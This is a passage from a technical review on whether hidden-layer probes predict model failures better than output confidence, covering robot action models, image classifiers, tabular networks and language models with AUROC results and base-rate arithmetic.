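The main monitor was a logistic regression trained on occluded attempts. A simpler one used the difference between the average activations of failed and successful attempts. For comparison, Mahato and Ren also slightly shifted each image several times and measured how much the robot's chosen movements varied. These are the AUROCs for picking out the positive steps within failed occluded attempts:

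| Monitor | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.952 | 0.801 | 0.972 |
| Difference of averages | 0.666 | 0.585 | 0.654 |

Variation in the chosen movements had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. Nobody measured the probabilities the model assigned to its movements, so this comparison doesn't test output confidence.

The AUROC was 0.972, but the area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.352. This area averages precision over thresholds, so on average about two-thirds of the flagged steps lay outside the window. Guessing would do far worse, since the window covers only 16 steps of an attempt that can last hundreds.

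### What the readout may have recognised

The readout probably detected more than the black rectangle. All the steps in the main comparison came from occluded attempts, so the rectangle's presence could not separate positive steps from negative ones. Without retraining, the monitor also had an AUROC of 0.689 on failed attempts with camera jitter, which is well below 0.972 but better than guessing.

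The colour shift could not serve as a second transfer test because the robot had no failures in 100 attempts with shifted colours. This is odd, since it failed 43 times with clean images. Most of those failures should still have occurred under a harmless colour change, so the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way.

Familiar starting states are a more serious concern. The training and test runs used the same tasks, initial positions and random seed, and the image changes depended only on the seed, task, attempt and time step. A test run could therefore closely repeat a training run, and a readout with a weight for each of thousands of activations could have memorised the training run. In another set of results, each warning made the robot pause, which took it off its original course, and the AUROC at layer 16 fell to 0.815. This drop is consistent with memorisation, but pausing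 could also have lowered the AUROC in other ways.

The AUROC is calculated as if the 16 positive steps before a failure were separate cases, but they are nearly identical images from one event, so there seems to be more evidence than there is. Mahato and Ren give no confidence intervals and recommend calculating them by resampling whole attempts.

The readout might also have tracked elapsed time. If an attempt fails because time runs out, its last 16 steps are labelled positive, so a monitor that only counted steps would rank them perfectly. On a related set of robot tasks, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) found in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* that elapsed time alone identified every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When they compared attempts only up to the length of the shortest one for each task, its AUROC was 0.5.

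Finally, the monitor raised many alarms under normal conditions. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of steps with clean images exceeded it, and required two such steps in a row for a warning. The layer-16 readout still averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some may have been correct, since 43% of clean attempts failed, but a per-step limit on the alarm rate still allows many alarms in a long attempt. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 95% of 300-step attempts would have at least one.

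Frequent alarms also make the lead look longer. In occluded runs where warnings paused the robot, the layer-16 readout gave 10 warnings per attempt and had a lead of 182 steps. The difference of averages, which was much less accurate, gave 6.5 warnings per attempt and had a lead of 375 steps. With that many warnings, the first warning was likely to come early whether or not it was related to the failure.

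The experiment therefore shows that a linear readout can separate the steps before a known failure from other steps in very similar runs, but not that it can predict failure in a new run.

### Warning while recovery is still possible

A warning that comes before the recorded failure may still be too late to help. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured how early warnings came relative to a point of no return. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on all ten LIBERO-10 tasks and kept 95 runs for testing. For failed runs, they restored the simulator to a series of earlier moments and let the robot continue four times from each. The point of no return was the first of these moments from which all four continuations failed, as did all continuations from later moments.

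Their predictor read activations from the very first layer, averaged over 40 steps. Before the point of no return, it separated later failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.65. Re-expressing the activations as a small number of active features raised this to 0.71, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The results for the feature-based version show what a longer lead costs:

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures detected before the point of no return | Median lead of those alarms |
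|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At the strictest threshold, the alarm caught only a third of the failures in time and still interrupted one successful run in seven. These figures may overstate how well it detects failure, because success rates ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks and a predictor could do fairly well just by identifying the robot's task. Jadhav and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing failed and successful attempts only within the same task.

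### Transfer to new conditions

The fall from 0.972 to 0.689 under camera jitter is typical of trained monitors. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small recurrent network on a robot model's hidden states, using only the steps before each failure. They scored it by the share of failures it detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so an alarm unrelated to failure would score roughly 20%.

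The monitor scored 68% on skills included in its training and 39% on a skill that was not. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 71% and 16%, and a method that checks whether the robot's successive plans agree scored 25% and 22%. Hidden states thus contained more information about failure than plan agreement did, but much of what the monitors learned from them was specific to the training tasks.

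Thresholds also transfer poorly to unfamiliar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues chose thresholds meant to guarantee both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of timely detection. On familiar tasks, both guarantees held in every run for which the method could offer them. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of these runs, depending on the limit chosen.

Adjusting the threshold can't solve the whole problem, because it doesn't change which cases get the highest scores. Jadhav and colleagues replayed recordings of real robot arms in which the task and the controller version changed without notice. The AUROC of an unchanged monitor fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Refitting only the monitor's last linear layer after each attempt raised the post-change AUROC to 0.66. Refitting requires knowing whether each attempt succeeded, which is easy to find out for many robot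 tasks but not for a medical scan.

### Why most alarms can be false

When failures are rare, most of an alarm's warnings can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a network processes 10,000 inputs and fails on 1% of them, and an alarm detects 95% of the failures but also goes off for 7% of the other inputs. It gives 95 true alarms for the 100 failures and 693 false alarms for the 9,900 successes, so about 12% of its 788 alarms are true.

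Podolinsky and colleagues use the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(failure | alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of inputs that fail, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real in this example, F would have to fall from 7% to just under 1%. If fog raised the failure rate to 10% and nothing else changed, 60% of the alarms would be real. The same alarm can therefore be a nuisance on a clear day and useful in bad weather.

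Whether to act on an alarm also depends on the drawbacks of acting. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated when it is worth stopping a simulated robot and starting its task again. In one test set, 66 of 481 attempts failed. Even with a monitor that detected every failure immediately, the harm from unnecessary restarts would outweigh the benefit once the false-alarm rate exceeded about 3%. At 5%, about three-quarters of the alarms would be real, but restarting after every alarm would still do more harm than good.

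Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues reset each of the robot's 66 failed attempts to earlier moments, then tried either continuing or making a fixed recovery movement. In 32 of them, neither response met their standard of at least a one-half probability of success from any moment they tested. An earlier alarm would not have helped in those cases unless the robot had some other way to respond.

### Averaging over a batch

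A monitor can detect much smaller changes by averaging its score over many inputs. Suppose that a perturbation raises every input's score by δ standard deviations, and the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of detecting the change from the average of n inputs is

Φ(δ√n − 1.645),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For δ = 0.3, this is 9% with one input, 44% with 25 and 91% with 100.

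A batch alarm can't identify which inputs will fail, and it can't go off until the batch is complete. It also misses rare problems. If only one input in 100 changes, by 3 standard deviations, the average rises by just 0.03, and a batch of 100 again has only about a 9% chance of detecting it. Averaging is better at detecting fog that affects every image than the rare failures in the example above. Successive video frames help less than the formula suggests because they are not independent.

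Larger batches help a monitor detect a perturbation only if the perturbation changes the monitor's score. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested several monitors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, on data where a model's accuracy had dropped. On tissue images from a new hospital, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance detected the change in 16% of batches of 10 images, 40% of batches of 20 and 89% of batches of 50. On a newly collected set of everyday photographs, it detected the change in only 3% to 5% of batches, whatever their size.

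Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. With a 5% false-alarm rate per batch, the chance of at least one in 20 independent batches is 64%. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) therefore limits the chance of any false alarm, however long monitoring continues.

### Separating harmful from harmless shift

A batch monitor can correctly detect a change in the inputs even if the change does no harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as harmful if it raises the model's average error by more than a set tolerance. The method needs some labels. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) try to detect harmful shift without any labels for the new data.

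The CALD method monitors TabPFN and TabICL, two networks that classify the rows of a table. Both networks read a table's labelled rows together with the new ones, so they don't need retraining for each table. CALD takes a few labelled rows from the original data, called anchors, and a batch of new rows. It then briefly and temporarily retrains the network's output stage to classify the anchors correctly and to change the network's original answers for the new batch.

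If the new rows resemble the original data, these aims conflict, and the error on the anchors stays fairly high. If the rows lie in a different part of the network's internal representation, the output stage can change its predictions there with less effect on the anchors, and the error ends lower. CALD first runs the procedure on 50 batches of original data, then raises an alarm if the anchor error for the new batch is lower than in 95% of them.

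Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 data sets with batches of 128 rows. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which was the case in seven data sets. These are averages over the seven data sets in each group:

| Monitor | Alarm when the shift was harmful | No alarm when it was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
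| Output confidence | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |

The two distance measures raised alarms for most harmless shifts. In one data set, where the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points, the distance measures and output confidence raised an alarm every time, while CALD never did. On average, however, CALD with TabICL detected no more harmful shifts than output confidence and was only somewhat better at ignoring harmless ones. With TabPFN, it was no better than GradOrth at detecting harmful shifts and gave more false alarms. CALD may have had an advantage because its learning rate for each data set was chosen using examples of the shifted data, though Nguyen and colleagues report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

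They also explain why no monitor of this kind can be perfect. Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. If the correct answers for given inputs stay the same, the increase in error is

Q(M) − P(M),

where P(M) and Q(M) are the shares of original and new inputs that fall in M. For example, a bank might start to receive more applications from older customers. If the model handles them as well as younger ones, this difference is zero, but the representations still change. A monitor that sees only representations has no direct way to tell which ones belong to M. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just below the limit for harm, CALD raised an alarm at least 98% of the time.

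Ignoring harmless shifts can also conflict with giving an early warning. Nguyen and colleagues gradually increased the share of difficult images in a set of bird photographs. CALD's AUROC was 0.5 when there was no shift, and rose as accuracy fell. An alarm that tracked harm perfectly would sound only after accuracy had begun to drop, so it would have no lead in perturbation strength. Where labels arrive late, it could still reveal the drop weeks or months before they do. To warn before any harm occurs, a monitor has to react to a change that is still harmless, and it will raise a false alarm whenever that change goes no further.

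## What hidden layers add to the model's own confidence

The fourth premise is that changes in the hidden layers reveal failures that the model's output confidence does not. An alarm based on hidden layers can detect many failures and still add nothing, if an alarm based on output probabilities would have detected the same ones. Testing this premise therefore requires comparing the two alarms on the same inputs.

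### The output also reacts before the answer flips

Output confidence can also change well before the answer does. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* gives an example from a French maths question. With a few accents missing, the language model Qwen3-14B still chose the correct answer, but the probability it gave that answer had already changed. With one more accent missing, it chose a wrong answer.

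The same happened on average in two of the six models that *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* covers. Light edits to the input lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 80.65% to 80.48%, which is not statistically significant, but the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability rose significantly, from 0.506 to 0.520. Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern, and in the other four models neither change was significant. The penalty can't serve as an alarm because computing it requires the right answers, but its rise shows that the output probabilities shifted while accuracy barely changed.

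### Finding mistakes on corrupted images

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared output confidence with 19 other ways of detecting an image classifier's mistakes. Most of their tests used corrupted photographs, with 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Two further tests used photographs chosen for being hard to classify and artistic renderings such as cartoons. These are average AUROCs for separating wrong answers from right ones on three classifiers:

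| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Distance to k-th neighbour | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| TrustScore | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| CANARY (combined with confidence) | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Confidence beat every detector that relied on hidden features alone. TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class, came closest. On ViT-B/16 the Mahalanobis detector was worse than guessing because it tended to rate misclassified images as more familiar than correctly classified ones. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1, which helps this detector recognise unfamiliar images, raised its AUROC only to 0.46.

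These results are strong evidence against replacing confidence with novelty, because the positives are actual mistakes on perturbed inputs. However, they concern mistakes the classifier has already made, and don't show which signal would change first as a corruption grew stronger.

In a small test on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) found that combining a hidden-layer score with confidence made mistakes harder to detect. The score was the distance to the average of the predicted class. Alone, it had an AUROC of 0.822 for detecting mistakes, compared with 0.923 for confidence. A logistic regression on confidence and output entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) reached 0.924, but adding the distance lowered this to 0.881.

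Extra information should not hurt if there is enough data to learn how much weight to give it. The regression had 1,000 training images, and the network had misclassified only 76 of them. The distance measure was also very simple, and the test used one network and one training run.

Because of this loss, fewer answers could be accepted under a fixed limit on errors. Gogulapati used a separate set of labelled images to choose a threshold that guaranteed, with high probability, an error rate of at most 5% among accepted answers. With 1,000 such images, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test photographs and the combination that included distance accepted 80.6%. With 250, no threshold for that combination met the guarantee.

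### What survives the combination

Shin and Kim explain why many hidden-layer scores add little to confidence. Training makes the last layer separate the classes, and the readout already uses the directions that separate them, so a distance between classes measures much the same thing as confidence. In their experiments on ViT-B/16, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all the training data raised a detector's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the detector worked alone. When they combined the detector with confidence, the same change added only about 0.2 points.

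CANARY, their own method, looks for unusual features in the directions that matter less for telling classes apart. It first removes the 512 directions in which the last hidden representations of correctly classified training images vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from a new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class. Both this distance and the confidence then become percentiles: s_r is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance, and s_m is the corresponding share for confidence. The final score is

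S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r,

where a lower S means that a mistake is more likely. Suppose w is 0.9. An image with s_m = 0.5 and s_r = 0.01 scores −1.08, and one with s_m = 0.4 and s_r = 0.5 scores −0.89. The classifier is more confident about the first image, but its unusual features make it the more suspicious of the two.

CANARY's gain over confidence was 0.0008 on ViT-B/16, 0.0045 on ConvNeXt-B and 0.0088 on EfficientNet-B4, and was larger where confidence worked less well. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of their training showed the same pattern. CANARY gained 0.08 percentage points on the version with the better confidence signal and 0.42 on the other. The gains were small but consistent. By the main measure, CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 test conditions across five classifiers, and its losses in the other three were negligible.

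Shin and Kim also give a geometric argument for looking inside the network. A tiny movement of the representation changes the confidence only if it has a component along one particular direction, so on ViT-B/16, tiny movements in the other 767 directions don't change it. But the same is true of any smooth score that reduces a representation to one number. The argument shows that confidence could miss something, but only experiments can show that what it misses is related to errors. CANARY can miss errors too, because it can't detect an image that looks like a typical member of the wrong class.

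### Where confidence itself is misled

Output confidence is least useful when a perturbation raises it along with the error rate. Kalita and Singh tested this with a consistency score, based on how much a classifier's answer and confidence shifted when they applied the six mild changes from their no-flip guarantee to the image the classifier received. On clean images, the score detected mistakes less well than confidence did (0.819 against 0.876 for one group of networks) and took at least eight times as long to compute.

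The order reversed on images with grainy noise, where the consistency score had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin. Average confidence on these images exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. Blurring the image was the most useful single change, probably because it removes some of the noise and so reveals which answers depended on it.

This advantage is hard to use in practice because an operator would have to know the noise in advance and have labelled examples of it. When Kalita and Singh trained a combined detector on labelled images with the same corruption, the consistency measures raised its AUROC under noise by 0.13. The gain was only 0.009 when they trained it on clean images alone, and 0.002 when they trained it on every other family of corruption.

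The consistency score uses only outputs, but the adversarial tests also measured displacement, which is how far the last hidden layer's representation moves under the same six changes. The attack changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range to push the image towards a confident wrong answer. Confidence separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.37, because the model was more confident on the attacked images. Displacement reached 0.91 and doesn't require a clean copy of the input. This is the clearest case of a hidden layer adding information that confidence lacks.

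It is also a special case, because the attack was designed without regard to the detector. Displacement was worse than confidence at recognising ordinary photographs of an unfamiliar subject (0.77 against 0.89).

### Estimating accuracy over a whole data set

Confidence has also worked well for estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. Average thresholded confidence improves on mean confidence by using a threshold chosen on labelled data from the original setting. If the model is 90% accurate there, the threshold is the confidence that 90% of the inputs exceed. If only 75% of inputs exceed it in fog, the estimated accuracy is 75%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Kalita and Singh found that this method was wrong by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 for mean confidence and 12.4 when the consistency score replaced confidence.

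*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 changed data sets. It used Spearman's ρ to measure how well each method ranked the models by their true accuracy on each data set. One method, Dispersion, groups hidden representations by the model's own answers and measures how far apart the groups lie. Thresholded confidence ranked the models better than Dispersion on 22 of the 29 data sets. On the most severely corrupted ImageNet photographs, the correlation was 0.93 for thresholded confidence and 0.58 for Dispersion.

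The exceptions include both medical data sets that test a model on a different hospital or patient group. On tissue images collected elsewhere, Dispersion had a correlation of 0.75 and thresholded confidence had 0.30. On chest X-rays of the patient group that models handled worst, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.05. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident about groups that break a pattern in the training data. For example, if most of the blond people in the training data are women, a model may confidently classify a blond man as not blond. But Dispersion isn't a safe replacement for confidence, since its correlation on a collection of online comments was −0.85.

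### Removing confidence from a probe's score

The detectors described so far use fixed formulas for distance or movement. A probe instead learns from examples which directions in a hidden layer are associated with errors, so it could find a signal that these formulas miss. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of such a signal remains after removing the part that the model's confidence already captures.

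The experiment runs language models on Wikipedia articles. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If the model gives its top token a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11 when that token is right and at least 2.3 when it is wrong. The model's confidence is the same in both cases, so the experiment tests whether a middle layer can distinguish them.

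A partial correlation measures how strongly two quantities go together once a third is held constant. With a single control z, it is

ρ(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where each r is an ordinary correlation. Suppose a probe's score correlates at 0.5 with the loss and at −0.6 with confidence, and confidence correlates at −0.7 with the loss. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.42)/0.57, or 0.14. Most of the probe's apparent skill would then come from tracking confidence.

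Carmichael used ranks instead of raw values and two controls, output confidence and the length of the activation vector (its norm). The probe was a single linear map from one layer. It learned to predict whether the loss at each token was higher or lower than these two controls would suggest. On GPT-2, the controls had the following effect:

| Controls | Correlation between probe and loss |
|---|---|
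| None | 0.514 |
| Output confidence | 0.289 |
| Confidence and activation norm | 0.289 |
| Confidence, norm and output entropy | 0.211 |
| Confidence, norm and a predictor trained on the last layer | 0.140 |

The predictor in the last row is a small network that estimates the loss from the last hidden layer, so controlling for it removes any information that is still present in that layer in a form the predictor can use. The remaining partial correlation of 0.140 reflects information that the middle layer provides and this predictor did not recover. This effect is real but small, explaining about 2% of the remaining variation in the ranks. The entropy row matters more to an engineer deciding whether to read activations at all, because entropy is as easy to obtain as confidence.

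GPT-2 was also a favourable case, because controlling for confidence and norm lowered its correlation by 44%, compared with an average of 60.3% across 14 models and a maximum of 76%. Two checks suggest that the remaining correlation is not an artefact. A probe trained on shuffled labels had a correlation of only 0.014, and probes trained from 20 different starting points ranked the tokens almost identically.

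Carmichael also tried four hand-designed statistics on GPT-2, and none kept a useful signal. The activation norm scored −0.002, the sum of squared activations −0.010, the share of active units −0.057 and the entropy of the activations −0.110, while the probe scored 0.282 on the same layer. The first two scores are near zero largely because the norm is one of the controls and the sum of squares ranks vectors in the same order as the norm. The other two results are more informative, but neither statistic measures displacement, novelty or fragility.

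### One error in eight

To test whether the remaining signal is useful, Carmichael used confidence and the probe as separate alarms, each flagging 20% of the tokens, and counted any token with a loss above the median as an error. In six language models, the errors that the probe flagged and confidence missed made up 12% to 15% of all errors. Without further training, the probes did about as well on question answering, where this share was 10.9% to 13.4% in seven of nine tests. The study's best-known figure, about one error in eight, comes from these results.

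Chance accounts for most of the errors that the probe catches and the model's confidence misses. An alarm that flags 20% of tokens at random will catch 20% of the errors that confidence misses. On GPT-2, that is 13.0% of all errors, and the probe caught 14.9%, a gain of 1.9 percentage points. The gain was 2.7 points when each alarm flagged 10% of tokens. On two Llama models with almost no signal left after the controls, the probe still caught 11.6% and 12.0% of all errors that way. Carmichael reports the chance level for GPT-2 but not for the question-answering tests, so the benefit there is unknown.

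Using the probe alongside the confidence alarm also flags more tokens than using the confidence alarm alone. Lowering the confidence alarm's threshold could flag just as many, and the study doesn't compare the two approaches. The probe was close to chance on fluent falsehoods, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 on three models. Fluent falsehoods are perhaps the confident errors that users would most want to detect.

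### A signal that training can erase

The signal that remains after the controls varies by model. Carmichael examined Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same texts by nearly the same procedure. In six of its eight sizes, the correlation after controlling for confidence and norm was between 0.21 and 0.38. In the other two, with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, it was about 0.10, close to the level of an untrained or underpowered probe. Only these two sizes have 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. A third model of the same design, trained on a version of the texts without duplicates, also had a correlation of 0.10. Probing other layers or using a more flexible probe did not raise the signal to the level of the other sizes.

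The 1.4-billion-weight model did have the signal earlier in training. Carmichael trained new probes on saved copies of it and, for comparison, of a one-billion-weight model. After 256 training steps, the correlation was 0.297 for the larger model and 0.315 for the smaller one. Both fell below 0.15 around step 16,000. The smaller model had recovered by step 32,000 and finished at 0.246. The larger one recovered briefly at step 64,000 but finished at 0.106, even though its predictions kept improving. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, ended at 18.4, better than the smaller model's 20.6.

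A model can therefore become more accurate while its errors become harder to detect from its hidden layers. An engineer would have to retest a probe after further training, even if the model had improved on every performance measure.

The evidence that the design causes the loss is weaker. Depth and the number of heads change together in these models, so either could be responsible, or neither. Carmichael's statistical test gives a p-value of 0.036 because, of the 28 ways to separate two sizes from the rest, separating the two weak sizes produces the largest gap. But separating the two lowest values always produces the largest gap, so the test is valid only if someone had singled out this pair beforehand. A fairer test would use the probability that the two lowest sizes share a design by chance, which is 7% because two of the 28 pairs have the same numbers of layers and heads. The model trained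 without duplicates strengthens the case somewhat.

The correlation evidently depends on a model's training procedure as well as its design. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B all have 32 layers, 32 heads and 4,096 activations per token in each layer, but their correlations are 0.313, 0.093 and 0.240, respectively. The paper's title is therefore too strong. The largest model in the study has 32 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to the much larger commercial models.

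### Predicting success before the first word

Researchers can also probe a language model before it writes anything. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to solve maths problems step by step. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and trained a small network on it to predict whether the final answer would be right. Half the answers in each test set were right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

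| Problems | Llama: probe | Llama: text only | Mistral: probe | Mistral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 60.0% | 53.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| School exercises | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The text-only baseline is BERT, a separate language model that was given the same problem but not the hidden states. The probe did better in all six cases. Each test set had 1,000 problems, so the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 percentage points, and the smallest differences may be due to chance.

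Carmichael found almost no signal about token loss in Llama-3.1-8B. This is compatible with the result from Afzal and colleagues, because they predicted success on a whole problem instead of token loss and did not control for confidence. Their baseline shows that the probe captures information beyond the wording of the problem, but not that it captures information beyond the model's output probabilities.

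More recent studies leave the same gap. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model would solve a programming task, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. The advantage was much smaller against a stronger baseline in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), where a probe that reads a model's reasoning steps scored 0.81 and a text baseline scored 0.77 to 0.78.

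### The missing test with perturbed inputs

Carmichael studied errors on ordinary, unperturbed text, so the results can't show whether a middle layer warns of brittleness. Testing this would require each text in its clean form and at several strengths of a perturbation such as typos. The probe would predict whether an answer that is right at one strength goes wrong at the next, rather than the loss at a single token. The controls would have to include confidence, margin and entropy on the same perturbed text. They would also have to include the kind and strength of the perturbation, because otherwise a probe that only detected heavy typos would appear to predict failure. The probe would also need to be compared with a predictor trained on the output probabilities with the same labels. All versions of a text would have to go in the same set, either training or test.

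Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, have come closest to such a test. They wrote physics problems in four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail, and used algebra software to check that the detail can't affect the answer. In one problem, the task is to calculate an object's kinetic energy, and the irrelevant detail is the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly whether the floor measured 10 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to the correct answer was only about 36% as high with the larger floor.

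Mishra and colleagues called a problem sensitive if the irrelevant detail reduced this probability by a factor of at least 1.65. Half of the 140 labeled problems were sensitive. Before the model wrote anything, a linear probe of layer 18 predicted which problems were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760 on 135 of the labeled problems. A classifier trained on the same labels, but using only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, reached 0.727.

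The entropy classifier and the probe may be equally good, since the difference of 0.033 between them has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The comparison is also slightly biased towards the probe, because layer 18 was the best of 28. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the entropy classifier detected 36% of the sensitive problems and the probe 29%. Adding hidden states to a model that combined several other signals raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the confidence interval for this gain also just includes zero.

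Even this study doesn't test whether hidden layers warn of failure, because it predicts a fall in the probability of the right answer, and the model may still answer a sensitive problem correctly every time. The study is also too small to settle the comparison. Confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so Mishra and colleagues would need roughly ten times as many problems to tell a difference of 0.033 from zero.
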